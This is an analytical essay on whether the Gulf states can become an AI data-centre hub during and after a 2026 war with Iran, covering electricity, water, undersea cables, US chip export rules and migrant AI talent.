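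He treats water only as a reason why cooling in the Gulf takes more electricity. An operator can save power by letting water evaporate, since each litre carries away roughly 0.7 kWh of heat, but the water must then be replaced. Removing 100 MW of heat from a data centre this way would take about 3.6 million litres a day. Kuwaitis use about 450 litres each per day, according to a June report by Arab Times (2026), so that is as much water as 8,000 of them use. Removing 5 GW would take as much as nearly 400,000 use. Evaporation also works poorly in humid air, which is common on the Gulf coast in summer. The alternative is chillers, which work like large air conditioners and need little or no water but more electricity.

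Gulf states have little natural fresh water, but they can desalinate seawater. A modern plant that does this with membranes uses about 3–4 kWh per cubic metre, so producing those 3.6 million litres would take an average of less than 1 MW. The electricity is therefore a minor obstacle. The greater difficulty is that a data centre cooled with this water would depend on a plant that Iran might attack.

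### Strikes on power stations and desalination plants

All six Gulf states rely critically on desalination, according to CSIS's *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries’ Desalinated Water Supplies?*, and many of the plants are physically joined to power stations. KLKN-TV's *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant, exposing water vulnerability* noted that a strike on the electrical equipment can therefore also stop water production.

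The first damage to power and water plants was mostly indirect. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that attacks on nearby ports, or debris from intercepted drones, had apparently damaged the Fujairah F1 power and water complex in the UAE and the Doha West desalination plant in Kuwait. On 8 March Bahrain accused Iran of damaging one of its desalination plants but did not say that any supplies had stopped.

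Successful interceptions also caused blackouts. In Kuwait, debris from one intercepted drone hit six high-voltage lines and cut power to large parts of two governorates and some of the capital, according to Middle East Online's *Drone debris knocks out six Kuwait power transmission lines*. Borbon's *Kuwait power outage* describes a similar incident in which debris disabled seven lines. Air defence around a data centre would not prevent this, because the lines that supply it may run many kilometres beyond the protected area.

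By April, Iran was attacking power stations directly. SpaceWar reported that drones damaged two Kuwaiti power and desalination plants on 5 April and shut down two generating units. The National's *Iran targets key infrastructure in Kuwait, Bahrain and UAE* (2026) listed power, water and petrochemical plants among that weekend's targets.

Kuwait's grid faced its hardest test in July, when Iran attacked the country's power and desalination plants on four consecutive days from 17 July (Naharnet, *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday*, 2026). Temperatures were above 45°C, and the electricity ministry had to disconnect generating units for repairs. MEES, an energy newsletter, reported that the ministry asked people to use less power between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. and that outages stayed small. Residents turned down their air conditioning, and consumption fell below the level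 the ministry had expected (Gulf Times, *Kuwaitis ration electricity as Iran hits power grid*, 2026). In September the electricity minister said the grid had withstood the attacks and record heat (Arab Times, *Kuwait's grid holds despite Iran attacks, record summer heat*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but his account fits MEES's July reporting.

The grid held partly because households gave up some of their cooling. Cutting back would be harder for a data centre. An operator can pause training a model, but customers expect answers at any hour, and the servers need the most cooling on the hottest afternoons. Kuwait has 19.63 GW of generating capacity, so a 1 GW data centre could take about 5% of it. During an attack like July's, the government would have to choose between powering the data centre and powering people's air conditioning, and the public might then start to care about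 data centres.

Backup generators can cover short interruptions, but at a site using 1 GW they would burn roughly 6 million litres of diesel a day, which would be difficult to deliver for long during a war.

Kuwait is also an exception to the claim that Gulf states can expand their electricity supply quickly. Its power stations are old, and their total capacity has fallen from 20.25 GW in 2021 to 19.63 GW, according to MEES. In June the government was still choosing an investor for a 1.1 GW solar project and had extended bidding for a 500 MW one, Arab Times reported. Alexander's examples of fast, cheap construction all come from Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

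Those two countries have most of the planned AI capacity, so their experience matters more to the argument than Kuwait's. *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026), from the conflict monitor ACLED, gives attack counts for all six states. ACLED found that Iran and the groups it backs in Iraq attacked non-military infrastructure at least 172 times between 28 February and 30 July. Its energy category includes oil and gas sites as well as power and desalination plants.

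| Country | Attacks on energy sites | All attacks on non-military infrastructure | Attacks that caused damage | Attacks after the June memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 18 | 49 | 40 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 25 | 43 | 38 | 10 |
| Bahrain | 8 | 34 | 23 | 7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 22 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Qatar | 8 | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Oman | 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Of the attacks, 71% caused damage. This seems inconsistent with the interception rate of about 95% that Soliman calculated, but ACLED counts attacks on particular sites and probably leaves out many drones shot down far from any target. Results varied by country, with Saudi Arabia's defences stopping 18 of the 27 attacks there and Kuwait's stopping only 5 of 43.

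The UAE suffered the most attacks on non-military infrastructure, but none in the six weeks after the June memorandum. ACLED attributes this respite to Emirati diplomacy, which included restoring flights and trade with Iran. Over the same weeks, Iran kept attacking Kuwait and Bahrain, which had remained hostile to it and had attacked it in early July. The Abu Dhabi campus's power supply may therefore depend as much on the UAE's relations with Tehran as on interceptors, whose stocks have fallen during the war. ACLED warns that the respite could end if Iran came under heavy attack again.

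Gas supply is another weak point, because most Gulf power stations burn gas. Iran's targets in the UAE included the Habshan gas complex, run by Abu Dhabi's national oil company. Solar plants need no fuel, and their panels are spread over such a large area that one drone can destroy only a few. But they depend on substations and power lines to deliver their electricity, and these are as exposed as those in Kuwait.

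On this evidence, the war has not made Gulf electricity expensive or generally scarce, and Kuwait's grid survived repeated strikes. But the word "reliable" in Alexander's conclusion fits Saudi Arabia and the UAE better than Kuwait, and even in those two countries reliability depends on how long power stations go without being attacked.

### Why location matters for some AI work

A data centre also has to exchange data with its customers. About 99% of internet traffic travels through fibre-optic cables, and several large ones between Europe, Asia and Africa pass the Gulf states. Alexander names Meta's 2Africa, Alphabet's Blue Raman and the Indian company Reliance's India-Europe-Xpress. Gulf telecoms companies are partners and investors in many such cables. Alexander argues that data centres in the Gulf can serve users in the Middle East, Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe with less delay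 than those in the United States or East Asia.

Network delay does not matter for training, because the finished model can be copied to wherever people will use it. For inference, its importance depends on the task. A signal in optical fibre takes about one millisecond to travel 100 km and back, so a data centre 10,000 km away adds at least 100 milliseconds. In that time a car at 100 km/h moves nearly three metres, which is too far if it is waiting for an instruction. But someone who waits ten seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice an extra tenth of a second, and an AI agent that works on a task for an hour could run on any continent.

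Alexander expects inference to take up a growing share of AI computing, which would make location more important. Whether it does depends on which kind of inference grows. If most of it is long tasks for agents, a Gulf data centre can serve customers in America, but American data centres can serve the Gulf's neighbours just as well. The Gulf's location is therefore an advantage for fast, interactive services in the surrounding regions, but matters little for much of the rest.

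Sources disagree about how much data traffic passes through the region. Alexander says the cables there transmit about a fifth of global data. Steptoe, an American law firm, gives 17% for the Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and 1% for Hormuz. Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography puts the Red Sea's share at about 3% of global international demand and around 10% of traffic between regions, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). His figure for Hormuz is less than 1%. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of traffic, but Steptoe's and Mauldin's figures are both higher for the Red Sea route than for Hormuz.

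Access to undersea cables differs among the Gulf states. Saudi Arabia has a long Red Sea coast, Oman faces the Arabian Sea, and the UAE has a short coast outside the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have coasts only inside the Gulf, so their traffic must pass through the strait, which Iran borders, or cross a neighbour's network.

### The threat to the cables

Cables are easy to damage even by accident. Alexander recalls that in February 2024 the cargo ship *Rubymar*, after being attacked by the Houthis, dragged its anchor and cut three cables in the Red Sea. According to Steptoe, two of the systems that serve the Gulf, FALCON and Gulf Bridge International, run through Iran's territorial waters, so Iran would not need to search the open sea for them.

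Iran made the threat explicit in October 2026, when a senior Revolutionary Guards official said it could target seven cables beneath Hormuz if its own infrastructure came under attack. An industry group had counted only five active systems there in May, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Guard Cites Hormuz Cables* (2026). Two Iranian security officials told Reuters that detailed plans existed, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs. In early November at least four ships, three of them tankers under US sanctions, slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near important cables (Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026)). The ships could have been preparing for an attack, sending a warning or trying to hide cargo.

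Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Reuters that the threats are meant to make Gulf governments and American companies press Trump to avoid another campaign. A threat can serve that purpose even if no cable is cut, because it gives a company a reason to hesitate before signing a ten-year contract.

The damage from an attack would depend on how much traffic operators could reroute. Mauldin expects cuts in Hormuz to have a limited global effect, but they could still disrupt a large share of Qatar's traffic. Cutting cables could slow or cut off service to the foreign customers a hub needs, though it would not destroy a data centre or stop it from training a model. Repair ships would have to work within range of Iranian weapons, and The Straits Times adds that insurance costs and permits to enter territorial waters could cause further delays.

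### The unfinished 2Africa cable

The war has already stopped work on new undersea cables. The Gulf branch of 2Africa, called Pearls, was to link Oman, the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraq. In March the contractor, Alcatel Submarine Networks, declared force majeure, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from fulfilling its contracts. Total Telecom reported that the company's cable-laying ship was stranded at Dammam in Saudi Arabia.

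Heise online's *Submarine cable system 2Africa* reports that most of the 2Africa cable in the Gulf was on the seabed but did not yet reach all of its landing points. EnterpriseAM's *Iran war delays Meta’s subsea cable plans in the Gulf* notes that the cable had landed in the UAE earlier in the year. The Emirates are therefore closer to benefiting than countries still waiting for a connection.

Finishing the Gulf branch would still leave a gap in the Red Sea, where, Alexander writes, Meta had already halted work because of the Houthi threat. EnterpriseAM reported that work in the Gulf would not resume as soon as the fighting stopped. Steptoe expected a long delay even with a peace deal, which had not been reached by early December.

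### Routes over land

Cables across Syria and Iraq could reduce the dependence on both straits. Alexander describes two projects worth a combined $1.5 billion, both announced in February 2026, the month the war began. Under SilkLink, the Saudi telecoms company stc will upgrade Syria's domestic and international fibre network. Under WorldLink, a consortium from the UAE and Iraq plans an undersea cable between the two countries and a land cable from Iraq to Turkey. Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on undersea and land connections across the Middle East by 2030, according to The Straits Times.

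These sums are small compared with the cost of the data centres the cables would serve, so money should be less of an obstacle than security. Alexander based his hopes on greater stability in Syria and Iraq, but Iran-backed groups in Iraq have since taken part in attacks on the Gulf states. WorldLink would avoid Hormuz but remain within Iran's range, because it would cross Iraq and its undersea section would run up the Gulf. A Saudi route through Syria to the Mediterranean would avoid both the Gulf and the Red Sea, but its value will depend on whether Syria stays calm enough for crews to build and repair the network.

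## American chips and Gulf alliances

Gulf governments can provide land and electricity themselves, but they need the US government's permission to get the chips. Nvidia, an American company, has close to a monopoly on the chips that train and run AI models, and factories in Taiwan make them. US export law covers goods made abroad with American technology, so a chip going from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can still need a licence from the US Commerce Department. Alexander calls access to such chips the most significant constraint on AI development in recent years. He counts the Gulf's international relationships as an enabler because good relations with Washington help it get chips, and its ties to other countries may also bring in customers.

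### From the Diffusion Rule to the first licences

Alexander says Washington rations advanced chips to ensure American companies have enough and to keep the chips from adversaries, especially China. Its policy has changed several times since the start of 2025.

| Date | American decision | Meaning for the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Chip exports would depend on each country's tier |
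| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the rule, and the president visits the Gulf | Preliminary agreements on chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| October 2025 | First licences for American customers in the UAE | Nothing yet for Gulf companies |
| November 2025 | First licences for G42 and HUMAIN | Both can buy Nvidia's high-end Blackwell chips |
| July 2026 | Licence-free access for the UAE government and approved companies | No change for Saudi Arabia |
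| November 2026 | New licence requirement for data centres with large Chinese customers | Fewer potential customers |

Alexander writes that the Trump administration rescinded the Diffusion Rule before it took effect, but the administration had only announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal repeal came in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and for the 18 months between the announcement and the repeal, it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied.

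During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE reached a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and Saudi Arabia announced a deal for 18,000, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. Export licences came more slowly than either country had hoped. HUMAIN's first chips reached Saudi Arabia in January 2026, just before the war.

Alexander writes that the agreements require American companies to operate the data centres that use these chips. Washington also attached security and reporting requirements to the Saudi exports, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. The operator requirement conflicts with Saudi Arabia's growing desire to own and run the hardware itself, as The Washington Institute's *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening*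 (2026) points out.

Construction will probably limit the UAE more than export licences will, as long as Washington keeps to the agreement. A Blackwell chip needs roughly 2 kW, including its share of the networking and cooling, so the UAE's annual allowance of 500,000 chips would use about 1 GW. At that rate, the UAE could fill its planned 5 GW campus in five years. The two buildings that Khazna has finished there have room for about 100,000 chips, a fifth of one year's allowance.

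### G42's break with China

Politicians of both American parties have worried that China could get access to chips sent to the Gulf, either through re-exports or through partnerships with local companies. Washington had a similar worry in the late 2010s, when it pressed Gulf states not to buy mobile network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Alexander notes that several bought it anyway, even after the United States made the issue a condition of selling F-35 fighter jets to the UAE.

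Unlike the telecoms companies, G42 gave in to American pressure. In late 2023 it decided to reduce its Chinese ties, then removed Huawei's hardware from its data centres and sold its shares in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Alexander attributes the difference to the quality of the alternatives. Huawei's network equipment was cheaper than its rivals' and about as good, whereas American companies had a large lead in AI. If he is right, Chinese chips catching up with American ones would weaken Washington's influence.

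Alexander presents the break mainly as G42's own strategic choice. The IISS analysis puts more weight on Microsoft, which made the break a condition of its $1.5 billion investment in 2024. Both can be true, since G42 may have chosen to accept terms it could not avoid. The benefits came slowly, as the Biden administration apparently allowed only mid-range chips into the UAE, and only for Microsoft's own data centres. American officials also reviewed G42's links with Cerebras, a US chip designer that depended on G42 for most of its orders, and Cerebras had to postpone its stock market listing.

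Saudi Arabia has not cut ties with Huawei, which still has a role in stc's 5G network. HUMAIN nevertheless got its first chip licence in the same month as G42. The IISS analysis raises the possibility that the United States is unwilling to press Riyadh as hard as Abu Dhabi, or that the US-Saudi relationship is too large for it to try.

### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

In January 2025, four months before the chip agreements, a company linked to G42 paid $500 million for a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company then majority-owned by the Trump family. The purchase became public in February 2026. MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. A company that issues stablecoins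 can invest the dollars it receives for them and keep the interest. At a hypothetical 4%, $2 billion would earn it $80 million a year until the holders cashed in their tokens.

Alexander reports concerns that these deals influenced the licensing decisions, but both governments deny it. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove that the deals had any influence. HUMAIN also received a licence, and Alexander mentions no Saudi stake in World Liberty, so buying a stake was probably not a requirement. However, Trump's businesses have other relationships in the Gulf.

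Whatever the truth, the affair makes the UAE's access to chips a partisan issue. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has called for the commerce secretary to testify about the latest concessions to the UAE. A company making ten-year plans for a data centre has to consider how a future administration might treat permissions this one granted.

### Selling computing to other countries

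The Gulf states also hope to supply AI to countries that have few chips or data centres. Alexander thinks the Gulf states' money, political neutrality and ties to American companies make them attractive partners.

One offer is the "digital embassy", which lets a foreign government store its data and run its software in a Gulf data centre under its own law, much as a state keeps control of its embassy abroad. G42 launched its version in January 2026, and HUMAIN has a similar service. G42 presents its version partly as a temporary solution for countries that want to build their own data centres later, perhaps with G42's help.

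The promise is harder to keep if an American company operates the building. Under the US CLOUD Act, American courts and investigators can demand records from US-based operators wherever the servers are, as the IISS analysis explains. Even if Kenya's government had a contract that recognised only Kenyan law, for example, an American court could order the operator to hand over its data. Encryption protects stored files if the customer holds the keys, but a server normally has to decrypt a question before a model can answer it. The IISS analysis warns that such questions can be sensitive because they reveal which crises a ministry is preparing for. Digital embassies are therefore better suited to backup copies than to confidential AI work. After the data losses in Bahrain, a cautious government would also want another copy outside the Gulf.

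Gulf companies and institutes are also developing models for languages that the largest AI companies have served less well. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM and Qatar has Fanar, both for Arabic, while G42 has developed NANDA for Hindi, the language of one of the UAE's largest migrant communities. These models could attract customers in India or Egypt, although those customers could also run them on servers in their own countries.

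In May 2024 G42 and Microsoft announced one of the earliest large projects abroad, a 1 GW data centre in Kenya that would use geothermal power from the Rift Valley and offer a Swahili model. The American and Emirati governments both supported it, but Alexander writes that it appears to be on hold. He doesn't explain why. Its size may be part of the problem, since Kenya's power stations have a total capacity of only a little over 3 GW.

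G42 has more recently made agreements in Vietnam and in India, where it and Cerebras plan to build a supercomputer. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat whom Alexander quotes, thinks Gulf networks can take American technology to places "where U.S. tech firms rarely venture alone". That is a good reason for Washington to keep working with G42. But a data centre in Kenya or India adds to G42's business without making the Gulf a hub. Only the digital embassies would bring foreign demand to servers in the Gulf, and Alexander names no country that has signed up for one.

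### What happened to Alexander's forecast

The Gulf states had strongly advised against the war and were frustrated when the United States escalated it after Iran began attacking them. Khalaf Al Habtoor, a Dubai property billionaire, said so bluntly in an open letter to Trump. Some analysts expected Gulf governments to turn more towards China and Russia. Alexander expected the balance of their partnerships to shift somewhat, but without a sharp break with Washington that would affect AI. He added that the United States might feel a need to look after the relationship, perhaps by easing chip exports.

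Three months later it did so, at least for the UAE. On 10 July the Commerce Department gave the country's government and a list of approved companies access to AI chips without individual licences. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that the list includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, and the UAE operations of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX still needs licences, but the department promised to "favorably review" its applications.

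The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did this by moving the UAE into Country Group A:5, which otherwise consists of NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the only member that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the rule widens access to licence exceptions, which are standing permissions that apply only if the exporter meets certain conditions. The firm cautions against press reports that called the trade licence-free. UAE companies that are not on the approved list gain much less.

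Both Alexander's forecast and his reasoning held up. The department cited the war as one reason for the change, saying the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in it. But the war may only have hastened a decision that was already likely. The department also described the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework, which predates the war by nine months, and American chip companies stood to gain from the rule with or without the war.

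Saudi Arabia is not in the group, although Iran attacked it too. The UAE's stricter break with Chinese suppliers and its role in the war may each explain part of the difference. By July the UAE had a clear advantage over the other five states, although Alexander had written of relations between Washington and "the Gulf states" as a whole.

Other signs point to continued cooperation. According to Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026), a tour of the region by the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, made it "unmistakable" that Washington now values the Gulf for AI infrastructure as well as for oil and military bases. The export rule is stronger evidence than this Saudi newspaper's reading of a diplomatic visit. In November the UAE and Qatar joined the United States, Israel and other partners in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a shared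 understanding of the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains need and how to protect them (Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026)). The declaration proposes five working groups but includes no commitment to supply chips.

### The November 2026 rules

The next change came from America's rivalry with China, which Alexander had listed among the Gulf's continuing challenges. In November Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a scandal that included the alleged rerouting of the company's most advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department then issued new export rules, which took effect on 19 November.

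Earlier controls concentrated on where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import them could still rent time on chips in another country. The new rules restrict this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of such companies.

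The limit is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One B200, a Blackwell chip, scores about 36,000 by Nvidia's published specifications. A data centre would reach the limit by renting out about 330 B200s, which would use less than 1 MW. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold 300 times as many of these chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites. This rule could matter to the UAE if it disperses its campus.

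Data centres that were already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers later changes of use, so a Gulf company that buys chips for a local bank and then rents them to a Chinese customer may need a new licence, even if the chips have been in the country for years.

The November rules also restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one called D:4. All six Gulf states had long belonged to D:4, but the July rule had removed the UAE, so the change widened the gap between the UAE and its neighbours.

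In The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* (2026), Elizabeth Dent argues that the rules leave significant loopholes in the Gulf. China could gain access through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected software, whether or not the company that owns the chips knows. She wants independent checks of G42's operations, ownership and partnerships, because in her view diplomatic assurances cannot settle doubts about its past. She thinks Saudi Arabia poses a similar challenge, and that its assurances become harder to believe as it keeps working with Chinese technology companies.

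Dent identifies ways chips could be misused but does not show that G42 or HUMAIN has misused any. Her argument still matters to investors because Washington may demand inspections next. Inspections would raise costs and could deter governments that want a digital embassy for privacy. They could also make the Gulf's access to chips more secure, because a hostile Congress would find it harder to attack a clean inspection record than a promise not to misuse them.

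### Chinese models and European partners

The Gulf states have kept open the option of working with Chinese companies. At a Saudi technology conference around the start of September, HUMAIN announced several deals with American companies, including a 250 MW data centre with Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI. In the same week, there were also Saudi agreements with the cloud businesses of ByteDance and Tencent, and an Arabic-language model built on the platform of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Dent concluded that Riyadh still prefers American partners, because most of the partners HUMAIN listed are American.

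Chinese models are harder for Washington to keep out than Chinese hardware, because anyone can download an open model and run it on American chips. Abu Dhabi's AI university did this with K2 Think, a reasoning model it built on Alibaba's Qwen with help from G42 and Cerebras. G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, but the IISS analysis found no evident contractual barrier to using a Chinese model. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) suggests that the US may struggle to counter powerful, cheap, open models with chip diplomacy.

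Such models became more attractive in June, when an American export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. *The Sovereignty Paradox*, by the consultancy Axon Partners Group, presented this as a warning to governments in the Middle East. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In September, Haefner's *AI’s biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency* (2026) also warned business readers in the UAE that companies tied to a foreign AI platform can lose it through a decision in another capital. Nobody can remotely switch off a model that a company has downloaded to its own servers. But the company would still need chips to run it, and rebuilding public services around a different model later could be expensive.

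In AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026), Jesse Marks argues that European AI companies could rent computing capacity in the Gulf without raising the same American fears about China. Gulf investment in Europe is also growing. MGX and its French partners now plan to expand their AI campus project to as much as 3 GW, and in September the UAE announced a €40 billion investment package in Germany that includes about 1 GW of data centres.

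So far, these deals send Gulf money to Europe, while European demand for servers in the Gulf is still mostly hoped for. The deals also wouldn't reduce the dependence on American chips, since Nvidia is a partner in the French project. European customers would help replace the Chinese customers that the November rules make harder to serve, but only if they were willing to run their work in a region at war.

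### Dependence and bargaining power

The IISS analysis calls the Gulf's position a "sovereignty paradox". Governments are spending heavily on AI infrastructure so they can control it themselves, but they need American permission to build it. By this argument, the advantage Alexander lists is a dependence on a country whose policy has changed repeatedly in two years.

Having the chips reduces the dependence only for a while. A 1 GW data centre that has 500,000 chips and replaces them every five years would need 100,000 new ones a year to maintain its capacity. If Washington stopped issuing licences, the servers would keep running, but the site would gradually fall behind its competitors.

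The Gulf states have bargaining power. American companies want their orders, AI developers want their investment, and Washington needs their help against Iran. Saudi Arabia received chips without giving up Huawei, and in July the UAE obtained treatment that Israel does not have. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States among its reasons for the July rule.

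Saudi Arabia and the UAE, the two largest Gulf states, weaken this position by competing with each other. The IISS analysis compares them with oil producers in OPEC, which suggests they could buy chips jointly, but they are building separate systems and negotiating separately. Saudi Arabia cannot easily threaten to walk away if the UAE would take its place.

Many other countries also depend on American chips, including France, India and Japan, so the Gulf is at a disadvantage only if its permission to buy them is less secure than theirs. The UAE now formally ranks with NATO allies, but its status comes from a rule that a later administration could reverse, and it lacks the long record in export control regimes that supports most other members' standing. Saudi Arabia's access is even less secure. Alexander's enabler is therefore real, but the UAE has more of it than Saudi Arabia does, and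 the UAE's share has grown since he wrote.

### Helium and Taiwan

Chip factories also depend on supplies from the Gulf. Qatar extracts about a third of the world's helium from natural gas, and chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers, among other things. Alexander warned in April that the war was causing helium shortages that could affect chip production in Taiwan. Taiwan also generates more than 40% of its electricity from natural gas, much of it imported from Qatar, according to the IISS analysis. Closing the Strait of Hormuz can therefore delay deliveries of chips to Gulf data centres.

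This gives other countries a reason to want peace in the Gulf, but it gives Qatar little leverage in the meantime, because Qatar cannot threaten to withhold helium that it is already unable to ship. Chip factories can also recycle some of their helium and pay more for the rest, since helium is a small part of a chip's cost.

Alexander regards a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan as the most extreme political risk to AI development, because the island makes almost all AI chips. Some American sources think it could happen by 2027, and he suggests that the Iran war may have made it more likely. If China controlled the supply, it could demand political concessions from the Gulf states in return for chips. Alexander expects their many other ties with the United States to discourage them from accepting.

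A blockade would make it hard for the Gulf to get chips even if China offered nothing. Washington rations chips partly to make sure that American companies have enough, and very few would be left to share. G42 would be able to buy chips without a licence, but no one would be obliged to sell it any.

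## Migrant workers, citizens' jobs and AI

The Gulf states import most of their skilled workers as well as their chips. Alexander argues that openness to migrants helps the Gulf by letting it hire AI experts from anywhere, and that migrants would also cushion its citizens against job losses.

### Open migration, long-term visas and mass training

Foreign technicians helped build the Gulf's oil industry from the start, and the number of less skilled migrants has surged since. The UAE and Qatar have been the most open to migrants, who by Alexander's account now make up over 90% of their populations. Saudi Arabia tried from the 1980s to the 2010s to replace migrants with citizens. It has since become more welcoming because it needs migrants' skills and labour for Vision 2030, its plan to depend less on oil.

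A migrant's right to live in the Gulf traditionally depended on having a job there. The UAE's Golden Visas and Saudi Arabia's Permanent Residency remove this condition for some groups. The UAE's AI minister has also set up a programme to attract 100,000 coders and offer them Golden Visas. Skilled migrants seem to like the region. In a 2025 survey by InterNations, a network for expatriates, the UAE ranked seventh in the world, ahead of Oman (11th), Saudi Arabia (12th) and Qatar (20th).

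Governments are also training their own citizens in AI. In late 2024 Saudi Arabia's data authority launched a programme to train a million Saudis, and it passed that target within a year. Microsoft now aims to train three million by 2030. Alexander calls that a third of the citizen workforce, but it is probably more than half. GLMM's *GCC*, a set of employment figures from the Gulf Labour Markets and Migration programme, puts the number of Saudis in private-sector jobs at 2.4 million in 2024. For three million to be a third of the workforce, the state would have to employ more than six million others, and it employs far fewer. The number of people trained is also a poor measure of what they learned. A civil servant can learn to use a chatbot in a short course, but learning to build one takes years.

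### What the counts of AI talent measure

Alexander's main evidence that experts are coming to the Gulf is *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG counted 208,000 people with AI skills who moved to another country in the year to August 2025. The UAE attracted 6% of them, or about 12,500, double its 2024 share and the third-highest share in the world. Saudi Arabia attracted about 3%, and more than three people moved in for each one who left, the best ratio in BCG's comparison.

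BCG took these figures from public profiles on professional networks, not from immigration records. The Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025* explains that the company Revelio Labs collects the data from LinkedIn and other online sources and tries to correct for bias. BCG classed people as AI talent if they had a degree and at least one of 14 skills. These include large language models and neural networks, but also data science and Apache Hadoop, a tool for processing large data sets. BCG could therefore count an analyst at a Dubai bank as AI talent, the same as a researcher who trains advanced models.

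The totals also depend heavily on the method. BCG's 208,000 was a rise of 528% on 2024, which implies about 33,000 moves that year. BCG attributed the rise to a large increase in the number of AI experts worldwide. On those numbers, AI moves to the UAE would have gone from about 1,000 to 12,500. Much of that increase probably came from people who had learned some AI and added it to their profiles. BCG's *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) used a revised method and counted 315,000 AI moves in 2025, 12% fewer than in 2024. That implies about 358,000 moves in 2024, roughly eleven times the first edition's figure. BCG warns that the two editions are not directly comparable, but such a large difference makes the totals a poor guide to how many experts moved. The UAE's rank is more dependable, since the new edition has it close to overtaking Britain for second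 place in AI talent.

Stanford University's AI Index ranked the UAE third and Saudi Arabia eighth for net AI migration in 2024. That ranking also used LinkedIn data, so it is not independent confirmation that the UAE attracts AI workers. The International Finance Forum found that the two countries together have 1.1% of the world's AI workforce. That is about twice their share of the world's population, though rich countries can be expected to exceed the world average.

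None of these figures shows whether the newcomers work on AI in the Gulf, how good they are or how long they will stay. BCG's count also leaves out people without degrees, including many of the workers building the data centres. All the data are from before the war.

### Departures and hiring since the war began

In April, Alexander's only evidence was anecdotes of departures and a hiring slump reported by technology recruiters. He thought it was too early to know whether the damage would last.

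In early June, MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) reported that far fewer workers were going to the Gulf from the main countries that supply them. Later that month, Kumar (2026) wrote in *The Gulf Is Losing Its Workforce*, an opinion piece about ship and offshore crews, that workers were leaving "in significant numbers". But the June memorandum between Iran and the United States brought some people back, and in *Being home feels like a big exhale*, Husain, Palat and Gajitos interviewed expatriate families returning to the UAE.

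The best population figures are for Dubai. Christou (2026), in *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*, reports that by early August the emirate had 157,000 more residents than at the start of the year. The earlier loss of 61,000 was about 1.5% of a population of roughly four million. Dubai may not be typical, since the UAE escaped the summer attacks that hit Kuwait and Bahrain. Still, Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026), an AFP report from late August, found that foreign workers across the Gulf had largely stayed, despite layoffs and pay cuts in Dubai's service and tourism industries.

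These reports can all be true, because fewer migrants can arrive without those already there leaving early. If workers normally stay for five years, for example, a fifth of them go home each year and others replace them. Halving the number of arrivals would then shrink the workforce by a tenth in a year, even if nobody left early. Recruitment was still a problem in September, when Balaba (2026) reported in *Flight or plight* that the war had severely reduced the number of Filipinos going to work abroad, though experts expected a rebound in the Gulf once the region was stable. In October, Ullekh NP reported in *The Fire Reaches India* that Indian workers in the Gulf described growing fear and job losses, while business leaders insisted that the region was coping.

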